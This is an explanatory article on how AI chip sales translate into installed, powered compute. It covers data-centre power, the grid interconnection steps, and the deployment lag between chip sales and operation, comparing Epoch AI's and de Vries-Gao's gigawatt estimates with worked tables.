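# Power supply, chip shipments and the growth of installed AI compute

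## What has to happen before a shipped AI chip can run?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best known. Companies buy them by the million and run them in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that need cooling and a large supply of electricity. Vendors report revenue every quarter, but chip owners seldom disclose how many they are running, so estimates of the world's AI compute usually start from sales.

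The number of chips sold matches the compute in service only if buyers can power what they buy. Do power supply and grid connections hold back hardware that vendors have already shipped, and how large is the gap between chips sold and chips running? If power is easy to get, the gap is only the time it takes to install a server, and sales figures shifted by that delay give installed compute. Installed compute means chips that are in a data centre, powered and available for use, whether or not they are busy. If power is scarce, finished chips sit in warehouses and half-built halls, and sales figures overstate both how much computing the world can do and how much electricity that computing uses.

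Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, keeps the most detailed public count. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers chips that are ready for installation but "not necessarily already online in a data center". For the end of 2025, Epoch AI put cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity, explained below) and working capacity at about 16 million. It calculated working capacity from the sales figures by assuming a delay of one quarter, rather than measuring it.

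### From the packaging line to a working server

Nvidia designs the B200, a chip from its Blackwell generation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the silicon and joins the processor to its memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. Until that step the processor is only a component, so analysts use CoWoS capacity to estimate how many AI chips the industry can produce.

Nvidia then delivers the chip to a customer and books the revenue. The chip now counts as shipped, or sold, but outsiders learn of the sale only when Nvidia publishes its accounts. In October 2026, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but that Nvidia's latest accounts, which ran to July, included no Rubin sales.

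The company that buys an AI chip is often not the one that will use it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most Nvidia servers; by one estimate from 2023, complete servers from Nvidia itself made up only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Google, by contrast, runs the TPUs it buys from Broadcom, a chip designer that places the orders with TSMC. The number of steps left between a sale and a working machine can therefore depend on whose chip it is.

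Most Blackwell chips are installed in racks of 72, each about the size of a large refrigerator. Nvidia's *Hardware* guide to the GB200 system lists a rack's contents: 18 trays that each hold four GPUs and two ordinary processors, nine trays of switches that link the GPUs, power shelves, and pipework for liquid cooling. Lenovo, which builds the later GB300 version, fits the cooling circuit at the factory and tests it again at rack level, so the customer can put the rack straight into service. A shortage of any of these parts can leave a rack's 72 finished chips unused.

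The rack now needs a finished building, and an ordinary server room is not enough. A rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. In Lenovo's version, liquid removes about 90% of the heat and air removes the rest, so the site needs a coolant loop as well as cables and floor space. Power demand also rises with each generation. Nvidia gives about 120 kilowatts for the GB200 rack, Lenovo gives 135 for the GB300, and Nvidia plans around 227 for the newer Vera Rubin. A hall designed for one generation may lack the power distribution or cooling for the next.

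Energisation is the moment a utility allows the site to draw power from the grid. At some sites this happens before the racks arrive, and at others it happens after. Developers apply for power and put up the building while TSMC is still making the chips, and the chips can run only when both tracks are complete. Developers can also generate electricity on site, with or without a grid connection.

Once there is power, engineers check the electrical system, look for leaks in the cooling and test the network before they hand the machines to users. In *Counting Real AI Capacity*, the consultancy Creative Strategies counts fourteen steps, most of them physical or operational, between a GPU order and compute that an operator can bill for. The exact number depends on how one divides the process.

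### Watts, watt-hours and computing capacity

Watts measure power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and watt-hours measure energy, the total it uses over time. A machine that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour. Engineers size cables and power stations in watts because the equipment has to handle the highest draw. Yearly consumption is measured in watt-hours. A constant draw of one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours each).

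The thermal design power (TDP) of a chip or server is its rated maximum power, in watts. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so planners can use the same number for both the power supply and the cooling. Nvidia cautions that TDP is "not a prediction of observed workload power". Actual draw is usually lower, though it can briefly go higher. Lenovo's 135-kilowatt rack, for example, can reach 155 kilowatts at its peak.

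IT power is the combined power drawn by servers, storage and networking. Facility power is the draw of the whole data centre, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a PUE of 1.4 means 0.4 watts of overhead for each watt of IT power. Published PUE figures are usually yearly averages, but the ratio at full load matters more for sizing a site. Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE" of 1.4, the rounded average of two industry estimates, 1.44 and 1.35.

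With these definitions, we can calculate a GB200 rack's annual electricity use from its power draw. Epoch AI adds 14% to server power for the switches, management machines and other IT equipment outside the rack, then multiplies by the peak PUE. The last line of the table assumes, for illustration, that average draw is 60% of the maximum.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rack power | Nvidia's approximate figure | 120 kW |
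| IT power | 120 kW × 1.14 | 137 kW |
| Facility power | 137 kW × 1.4 | 192 kW |
| Yearly use at full power | 192 kW × 8,760 hours | 1.68 GWh |
| Yearly use at 60% of full power | 1.68 GWh × 0.6 | 1.01 GWh |

That works out at about 2.7 kilowatts of facility power for each of the 72 chips, so a 100-megawatt site could supply about 520 racks, or 37,500 chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average American household's electricity use at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day. By that figure, the rack at 60% uses as much electricity as 95 households.

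The starting figure for rack power is a little low. Supermicro lists 125 to 135 kilowatts for the same type of rack, and Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 megawatts for a block of eight racks with their networking and storage, or 150 kilowatts of IT power and 210 kilowatts of facility power per rack. The yearly figures are too high, because they use a PUE for full load, which overstates overhead on an average day. Starting from the chips alone requires a larger multiplier, because the rack figure already includes processors, switches and other parts inside the server. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.53 to account for those parts, and multiplies GPU power by 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 2.44, to get facility power.

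The 60% in the table is a utilisation rate, which in power estimates means average power draw as a share of the rated maximum. Some researchers instead use "utilisation" to mean how hard a server is computing. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) do this in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, and calculate power separately. The two figures can differ widely because an idle server still draws electricity, about 20% of its rated maximum in the study's main scenario. If a server computes at full capacity and full rated power for 20% of the time and idles for the rest, its computing utilisation is 20%, but its average power draw is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2), or 36% of the maximum.

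Computing capacity needs its own unit because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent compares chips with Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by the number of 8-bit operations each is rated to perform per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Capacity can therefore grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Power demand is not exactly proportional to either measure, since newer chips tend to do more work per watt.

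According to Ostrovsky, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide as of mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI had estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would together need about 30 GW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% that year. The computing capacity that vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

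### What a data centre needs from the grid

A data centre's operator asks the utility for a maximum power draw, called the grid interconnection capacity. The request covers facility power plus a margin, and the site rarely uses all of it. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres use around 50% of this capacity on average, because operators keep spare equipment and allow for maintenance. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. At 50% use, they would have needed grid connections for about 44 GW, twice their average consumption.

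A data centre with a grid connection also needs the grid to have enough generation at the peak hour. Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so power stations must match demand from moment to moment. Demand peaks on a few hot afternoons or cold evenings, and for most of the year there is spare capacity. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times. That cut equals about 22 hours of a site's average consumption. Ostrovsky adds that the technical problems are considerable, or data centres would already be doing it.

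A data centre can only use electricity that the grid can deliver to it. High-voltage lines must carry the power into the area, and transformers must step it down to a voltage the building can take. Power shelves in the rack then convert it to direct current at about 50 volts. Any of these links can be at capacity while the rest of the system has room. Data centres consume only around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but that demand is heavily concentrated in a few places, so a developer can't infer much about the nearest substation from a national surplus of power.

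The site also needs permission to connect to the grid. A data centre of tens of megawatts or more is normally a large load, a customer big enough to need its own study of whether existing lines and equipment can serve it safely. AI sites are difficult to study because, as the IEA points out, their servers' power use can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Quartz reports in *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy* that power companies in Virginia and Texas have so many requests that they charge millions of dollars for the study alone.

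A site can lack any one of these and have the others. A region may have spare generating capacity at peak demand but no line that can carry another 100 megawatts. Another site may be next to a line with plenty of room, in a region that can't meet any more demand on summer afternoons. Or the power stations and lines may both be sufficient, but the chips can't run because the site's application to connect is still waiting to be studied. People in the industry tend to call all of these a power shortage, but a new power station doesn't help a site that lacks a transformer or permission to connect.

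## How do analysts turn chip production into a figure for power?

No company or agency measures how much electricity the world's AI chips use. Google researchers reported in 2022 that machine learning had taken 10% to 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021, but Google has since stopped giving the figure and has called the distinction between AI and other computing "not meaningful". Analysts therefore count chips and multiply by the power that each chip and the equipment around it need.

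Two detailed public estimates start from different points in the supply chain. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 article in the journal *Joule*, Alex de Vries-Gao starts from the number of silicon wafers that TSMC can package and arrives at 23 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI works back from the revenue of the companies that sell the chips and arrives at about 30 GW for the same date. De Vries-Gao's figure is an average draw and Epoch AI's is a maximum, so they can't be compared without a conversion.

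### From packaging wafers to gigawatts

TSMC packaged the leading AI chips of 2023 and 2024, including Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's, using its CoWoS process. It repeatedly told investors in those years that it couldn't package enough chips to meet demand. If the packaging line was always full, its output equaled its capacity, which analysts try to estimate. De Vries-Gao uses capacity estimates of 126,500 wafers for 2023 and 327,400 for 2024. TSMC doesn't publish these numbers, but they are consistent with its statement that it more than doubled capacity in 2024.

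These wafers are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. TSMC cuts them into interposers, thin bases that connect a processor to its memory. Each chip needs one, so the size of the interposer determines how many chips a wafer can supply. A wafer supplies 29 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but only 12 to 16 AMD chips, because AMD uses larger interposers. De Vries-Gao ignores spoilage, which is below 1% for this type of packaging.

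Analysts put Nvidia's share of the capacity at 44% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, and AMD's at 8% and 10%. De Vries-Gao divides Nvidia's 2023 wafers equally between Hopper and the older Ampere generation. For 2024 he sets aside 43,000 wafers for Blackwell, which was just entering production, and gives the rest to Hopper. Multiplying the number of chips by their TDP, the rated maximum power, gives the following total.

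| Chip and year | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips | TDP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 | 400 W | 310 MW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 | 700 W | 561 MW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 | 700 W | 2,336 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 W | 211 MW |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 | 500 W | 84 MW |
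| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 | 750 W | 295 MW |
| All | about 256,600 | | about 5.8 million | | about 3,800 MW |

The total matches the article's 3.8 GW only if each Blackwell chip is counted at 700 watts, the low end of the range de Vries-Gao quotes. At 1,000 watts, the high end, it is 3.9 GW. The number of Blackwell chips per wafer is also uncertain. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated 14, but de Vries-Gao halved that to be cautious, because Blackwell needs two pieces of processor silicon where Hopper needs one, and Nvidia was struggling with a new variant of the packaging. Using 14 would add another 0.2 GW. Neither choice changes the total much, because Blackwell was a small part of 2024 production.

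Four more steps lead from chips to yearly electricity use.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips | sum above | 3.8 GW |
| All chips that TSMC packaged | 3.8 ÷ 0.57 | 6.7 GW |
| Complete servers | 6.7 × 1.79 | 12.0 GW |
| Average facility power | 12.0 × 0.65 × 1.2 | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity over a year | 9.4 GW × 8,760 hours | 82 TWh |

Nvidia and AMD together used 57% of TSMC's capacity over the two years. Much of the remainder went to custom chips such as Google's TPUs, whose owners don't disclose the dimensions or power ratings needed for a proper calculation. De Vries-Gao assumes that these chips draw as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's. He acknowledges that this is rough, and gives a range from 5.3 GW of average facility power for Nvidia and AMD alone to 9.4 GW if the assumption holds.

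The factor of 1.79 covers the rest of the server. Nvidia's DGX machines have a rated maximum power at least 79% above that of their GPUs. The last two factors turn the maximum into an average draw for the whole building. The 65% is the middle of a typical range for AI workloads. The PUE of 1.2 is well below the global average of 1.56 and equals the limit that German law sets for new data centres from July 2026. If all this hardware ran throughout 2025 with nothing added, it would use 82 TWh, about a fifth of the IEA's estimate for all data centres in 2024.

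In his own sensitivity test, the result depends most on utilisation and PUE. Varying utilisation from 55% to 75% and PUE from 1.1 to 1.3 gives estimates between 7.3 and 11.7 GW. The 65% utilisation figure is also ambiguous. If it means the share of time that servers are computing, and idle servers draw 20% of their maximum power, the average draw would be 72% of the maximum, which would raise the estimate from 9.4 to 10.4 GW.

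The 23 GW figure includes a forecast for 2025. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again that year, and de Vries-Gao assumed that the total power of the chips would double too. His figures work out to an average draw of about 2.6 GW for hardware from 2023, 6.8 GW for 2024 and 13.6 GW for 2025. Nearly 60% of the total therefore comes from chips that TSMC had mostly not yet packaged when the article appeared in June 2025.

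TSMC's packaging capacity seems to have doubled from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's study of chip components collected industry estimates that put monthly capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of these ranges, TSMC could package about 312,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025. De Vries-Gao's figures are 327,400 for 2024 and double that, 654,800, for 2025.

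Power per wafer is harder to check. The number of Blackwell chips per wafer does matter here, because Blackwell took over from Hopper during 2025. The average Nvidia or AMD wafer in de Vries-Gao's 2024 figures carries chips with a combined TDP of about 15 kilowatts. At 1,200 watts per chip, the rating Epoch AI uses for the B200, a Blackwell wafer carries 16.8 kilowatts if it holds 14 chips and 8.4 if it holds seven. If it holds seven, doubling the number of wafers would not have doubled the power.

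### From revenue to a count of chips

Epoch AI has the most information about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Nvidia's comments to investors indicate how much of that revenue comes from each chip generation, and press and analyst reports give approximate prices. Revenue divided by price gives the number of chips. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from Blackwell. Epoch AI puts the price of a chip between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000, roughly the middle of that range, Nvidia would have sold about 297,000 chips. The full range gives 262,000 to 333,000.

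Prices are the weakest input. Large customers get discounts, and some sales include a whole server, so part of the revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for one type of chip in one quarter is typically twice the bottom.

For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI has to estimate both the revenue and the price. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, had about $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2025 financial year and said that custom processors made up around 65% of such revenue in the third quarter. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the year's total to Google. It estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's estimate for the TPUv7 is around $12,000,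 in line with some outside reports, though one research firm put it at $8,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more TPUv7s.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other vendors. AMD's accounts combine AI chips with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI infers the split from occasional remarks by management. For Huawei, it relies on analysts, whose estimates differ. It settles on about 800,000 chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely within China.

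Nvidia's shipment figures provide a direct test of the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of processor silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. Its combined total of 6.84 million is within 3% of Nvidia's 7 million.

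Some of that agreement exists because the model already took the disclosure into account. Huang also said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, and Epoch AI adjusted its 2024 and 2025 Hopper prices partly in response to his figures. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, and the error there matters more for power because each Blackwell chip draws more. Replacing the model's counts with Nvidia's would add about 0.4 GW of chip TDP, or 0.9 GW including cooling and other equipment.

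Huang's number also helps estimate how many Blackwell chips come from each wafer. At seven per wafer, 3 million chips would have needed almost 430,000 wafers. TSMC packages a chip about eight weeks before it ships, so it must have finished these by around the end of August 2025. By the capacity estimates above, TSMC could package about 390,000 wafers in the first eight months of the year. Adding the 43,000 from 2024 gives just enough, with none left for Hopper, AMD or Google. A figure much closer to 14 chips per wafer is more plausible, and it supports the assumption that power doubled with capacity.

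The revenue method did worse with Amazon, for which there was little revenue data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early account of Epoch AI's methods, gives a range of 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a best estimate of 2.5 million. These figures were based on an estimate that two large Amazon campuses held 1.3 million chips and a guess that this was about half of the total. In February 2026, Amazon said it had "landed" just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted that figure, which is below the range it had considered plausible.

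Morgan Stanley's earlier estimate from packaging data had been closer. In early 2025, it used TSMC's wafer allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this looked too low, but Epoch AI's revised figure for 2025 is about 1.1 million.

### From chips to 30 gigawatts

Epoch AI converts its chip counts into power by multiplying each chip's TDP by the number sold, then multiplying the total by 2.5. The 2.5 is rounded up from 2.44, the factor for a GB200 rack, which is the product of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the building. The 1.53 is the server power per GPU, 1,833 watts, divided by the GPU's rated 1,200 watts.

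Readers can check Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW against a table it published in January 2026, which lists sales by chip and quarter, with the TDP of each chip. The chips' combined TDP is 11.8 GW, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 29.6 GW. The table has only partial fourth-quarter data for Nvidia and Google, and none for AMD. Epoch AI filled this gap in its estimate by extrapolating recent growth. If sales had instead stayed at the third quarter's rate, the missing weeks would add about 3 GW. The correction to Amazon's chips, which came after the estimate, would subtract 1.4 GW. The two changes would bring the total to about 31 GW.

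The right multiplier depends on the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives server power per GPU for four Nvidia generations, and the multiplier falls with each generation. The last two columns below apply the same 1.14 and 1.4 to each server.

| Chip | TDP | Server power per chip | Facility power per chip | Facility power ÷ TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 813 W | 1,297 W | 3.2 |
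| H100 | 700 W | 1,275 W | 2,035 W | 2.9 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 1,833 W | 2,926 W | 2.4 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 1,944 W | 3,103 W | 2.2 |

A multiplier of 2.5 is therefore too low for the H100 and too high for the GB300. These errors nearly cancel for the Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by October 2025, which total 15.6 GW with the single multiplier and 16.4 GW with a separate one for each type. As GB300 systems replace older ones, the single multiplier will increasingly overstate power, by up to about 13% for a fleet of only GB300s. Any multiplier for custom chips is closer to a guess. Amazon, for example, hasn't published official power specifications for Trainium2.

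Epoch AI's count of computing capacity has also grown since the power estimate. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents, leaving out most of Nvidia's last quarter. Epoch AI now puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million. The power estimate is consistent with this newer total. In a September 2026 model of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing, Epoch AI assumes that a typical mix of Nvidia chips provides 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, 20 million would need 21 GW of IT power, or almost 30 GW of facility power with a PUE of 1.4. This isn't independent confirmation, since both calculations use the same sales data and chip ratings, but it suggests that the January power estimate is still current for the end of 2025. The estimate is well below the present total, however. Epoch AI's *Data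 Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

### The two estimates on one basis

De Vries-Gao's estimate of 23 GW assumes that hardware runs at 65% of its maximum power on average. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 35 GW, the facility power needed if everything ran at full power at once. Epoch AI's figure on that basis is 30 GW. Applying the same 65% to it gives an average draw of 19.5 GW, compared with De Vries-Gao's 23 GW. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, which would put the average draw implied by its figure between 18 and 24 GW.

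Those results are closer than the calculations behind them.

| End of 2025 | De Vries-Gao | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | TSMC's packaging capacity | Vendors' revenue and chip prices |
| TDP of all chips | 16.5 GW | about 12 GW |
| Multiplier to facility power | 1.79 × 1.2 = 2.15 | 2.5 |
| Maximum facility power | 35 GW | 30 GW |
| Average draw at 65% | 23 GW | 19.5 GW |

De Vries-Gao counts over a third more chip power but adds less for everything around the chips. His PUE of 1.2 is reasonable as a yearly average but low for a building at full load, and he leaves out the network and storage equipment outside the servers. With Epoch AI's multiplier, his maximum would have been 41 GW.

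Little of the difference in chip power comes from Nvidia chips. For 2023 and 2024 together, de Vries-Gao estimates 5.21 million Nvidia chips from packaging wafers, and Epoch AI's table adds up to 5.13 million, with combined TDPs of 3.4 and 3.3 GW respectively. The two methods use different data for their main inputs, so their agreement on the totals is better evidence than either estimate alone, even though they disagree about the mix of chips. De Vries-Gao's equal split for 2023 gives 774,000 Ampere chips, compared with 286,000 in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI's figure is probably more accurate, because Nvidia had said by September 2023 that Ampere was near the end of its run.

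Custom chips account for most of the gap. De Vries-Gao assumes that they draw as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which implies about 7 GW of TDP for custom chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has a little over 3 GW for Google and Amazon, even with the inflated Trainium2 count. Its total omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but Epoch AI believes that all the chip families it leaves out provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. De Vries-Gao's figure for custom chips seems likely to be too high, and the assumption behind it inflates his total more than any other. If he had used 3 GW instead of 7, his maximum facility power would have been about 27 GW.

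Epoch AI's 30 GW estimate is most sensitive to the multiplier and chip prices. Each 0.1 change in the multiplier changes the estimate by 1.2 GW. If chips cost 10% less than Epoch AI assumes, vendors must have sold 11% more of them, which would add about 3 GW. Utilisation does not affect the estimate, because it is an estimate of maximum power.

A third estimate is much lower. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, projected that generative AI would draw 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025, or 6.5 GW with its PUE of 1.3. This figure is an average and covers only AI that produces text and images, whereas the chip counts also include hardware that companies use to recommend posts and select advertisements. The difference in scope could explain much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together used about 5.5 million H100-equivalents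 at the end of 2025. At 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, those chips would need 5.8 GW of IT power at full load and would draw about 3.8 GW on average. The Uptime Institute's 5 GW is compatible with that estimate, but is weak evidence of the total for all AI chips.

Both chip-based estimates count hardware that manufacturers have made or sold, whether or not it is running. De Vries-Gao counts chips when TSMC packages them, about eight weeks before they ship. At the 2025 rate he uses, eight weeks of production would need more than 3 GW of facility power, so counting only shipped chips would lower his maximum from 35 GW to about 32 GW. Epoch AI's estimate needs no such correction because it counts chips from delivery.

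## How long do sold chips wait before they run?

A typical AI chip probably waits about three months after its sale before it can run, but the evidence is thin. This wait, the deployment lag, starts when the vendor books the revenue and includes installation and any server assembly, transport and storage. In a September 2026 model of the computing that AI developers use, Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value, and acknowledges that detailed evidence is "lacking".

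### What companies have disclosed

The most useful figure comes from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave disclosed an installation time of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Both figures count from when the hardware reaches CoreWeave, so they exclude any time a server maker spends on assembly. Installation time can also be short because the buyer postpones delivery until a data hall is ready, in which case the wait for power comes before the sale and isn't counted in the lag.

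Delivered racks can sit idle for reasons other than a lack of power. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed the use of many of Nvidia's GB200 racks for months after cloud companies received them. Epoch AI concludes that an unusually small share of the computing capacity sold was running in the first half of that year. It knows of no comparable trouble with the later GB300. Someone who saw only the totals for those months could easily have blamed a shortage of electricity.

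Buyers seem to be installing the newest racks faster. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they took with Grace Blackwell, the previous generation. Nvidia has an interest in presenting a launch well, and the comparison may describe the first racks at the most capable customers rather than a typical delivery. But the launch was large, with Vera Rubin making up nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

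### How growth widens the gap

When sales are growing quickly, even a short wait leaves a large share of chips out of service, because so many of them are new. Suppose that the stock of all chips ever sold grows by a factor *G* each year, and that every chip waits *L* years before it runs. The chips running today are those that vendors had sold by *L* years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of *G^L*. So:

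running share = *G*^(−*L*)

If the total computing capacity of sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year and chips wait three months before they run, the share of sold capacity in operation is 2.5^(−0.25), or 80%. Epoch AI uses this calculation to estimate that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operational. A fifth of the world's AI computing capacity can therefore be out of service without any shortage of power. With a six-month wait, the share in operation falls to 63%.

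| Yearly growth in chips sold | 1-month wait | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 98% | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| 1.8-fold | 95% | 86% | 75% | 56% |
| 2.5-fold | 93% | 80% | 63% | 40% |
| 3.7-fold | 90% | 72% | 52% | 27% |

A three-month wait leaves 28% of chips not yet running at 3.7-fold annual growth, but would hardly matter in an industry growing by 20% a year. The formula ignores the retirement of old chips, and it works for chips, computing capacity or watts as long as *G* measures growth in the same unit. De Vries-Gao estimates that average power grew from 9.4 to 23 GW during 2025, or 2.4-fold, which also gives a running share of about 80% after three months.

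Epoch AI also applies its assumed lag to individual companies. It estimates that 74% of Meta's computing capacity was running at the end of 2025, with a range of 62% to 91%. That is about 1.7 million of the 2.3 million H100-equivalents that Meta owned. Its estimate for Google is 69%, with a range of 55% to 88%.

Both figures are estimates, and Epoch AI assumed the same lag for both companies, so the difference between them doesn't show that Google installs chips more slowly. Google's share is lower because its stock grew faster. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google owned 3.7 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, and Meta 2.8 times as many. With a wait of exactly three months, the formula gives 72% for Google and 77% for Meta. Epoch AI's results are slightly lower because it uses the timing of each company's purchases during the year instead of a constant growth rate.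 A change in growth also explains why Meta's estimated share rose from 68% at the end of 2024 to 74% a year later, although the assumed lag stayed the same.

### Why one typical wait misleads

The formula gives every chip the same wait, and real waits vary. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start almost immediately. The typical chip waits a year, so with 2.5-fold growth the formula would give a running share of 40%. The correct calculation treats the groups separately:

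- The third that starts at once is all running, which contributes 33% of the total.
- Of the two-thirds that wait a year, 40% are running, which contributes another 27%.

Together that makes 60%, 1.5 times the figure for a uniform wait. Using the average wait of eight months in the formula gives 54%, which is still too low. Any single lag leaves out the chips from the latest deliveries that start immediately, and those deliveries are also the largest.

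There could also be a real power shortage even when the overall share of chips running looks ordinary. Suppose that four-fifths of chips start after one month and the other fifth wait a year for a site with electricity. With 2.5-fold annual growth, 93% of the first group would be running and 40% of the second, or 82% overall. A uniform wait of three months gives 80%, but with no chips waiting for power, whereas in the first case 12% of all chips ever sold would be. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know how waits differ from site to site.

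Chips at the largest sites tend to start in blocks, so their waits vary more. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's campus near Memphis, Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 chips were online by October 2025 and the next 110,000 by April 2026. Epoch's satellite-based model showed only the first block running in January 2026. A chip that arrived early for the second block could have waited months for the rest of the block, even if the site had spare power.

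### Chips that have not reached a customer

An estimate based on TSMC's packaging lines, like de Vries-Gao's, also has to allow for the roughly eight weeks between packaging and sale. Epoch AI's study of chip components puts this stage at six to ten weeks and assumes that TSMC finishes the processor silicon about two weeks earlier. Adding a three-month deployment lag to the eight weeks gives 21 weeks from the packaging line to a working machine. At 2.5-fold growth, 69% of the chips counted at packaging would then be running. The shortest waits in both ranges would raise that to 80%, and the longest would lower it to 53%.

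Vendors also hold some stock. In January 2026, Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so the finished products would have sold for more than three times as much. Judging by Nvidia's accounts, the products it sold in the quarter to October 2025 cost about $15 billion to make, so the finished stock was less than eight weeks of sales at that rate.

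Trade rules can also keep finished chips unsold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and at the H100's power figures the stock would need about 1.4 GW, including cooling and other equipment. Nvidia had not sold these chips, so they are not among the 4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI considers sold but not yet running.

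Claims about warehouses full of Nvidia chips are hard to assess unless it's clear who owns the chips. Chips leave Nvidia's inventory once a customer takes delivery, whether they go into a data centre or into storage. The size of Nvidia's inventory therefore doesn't show whether customers are stockpiling chips, or whether they lack power.

### What Microsoft said about chips it could not plug in

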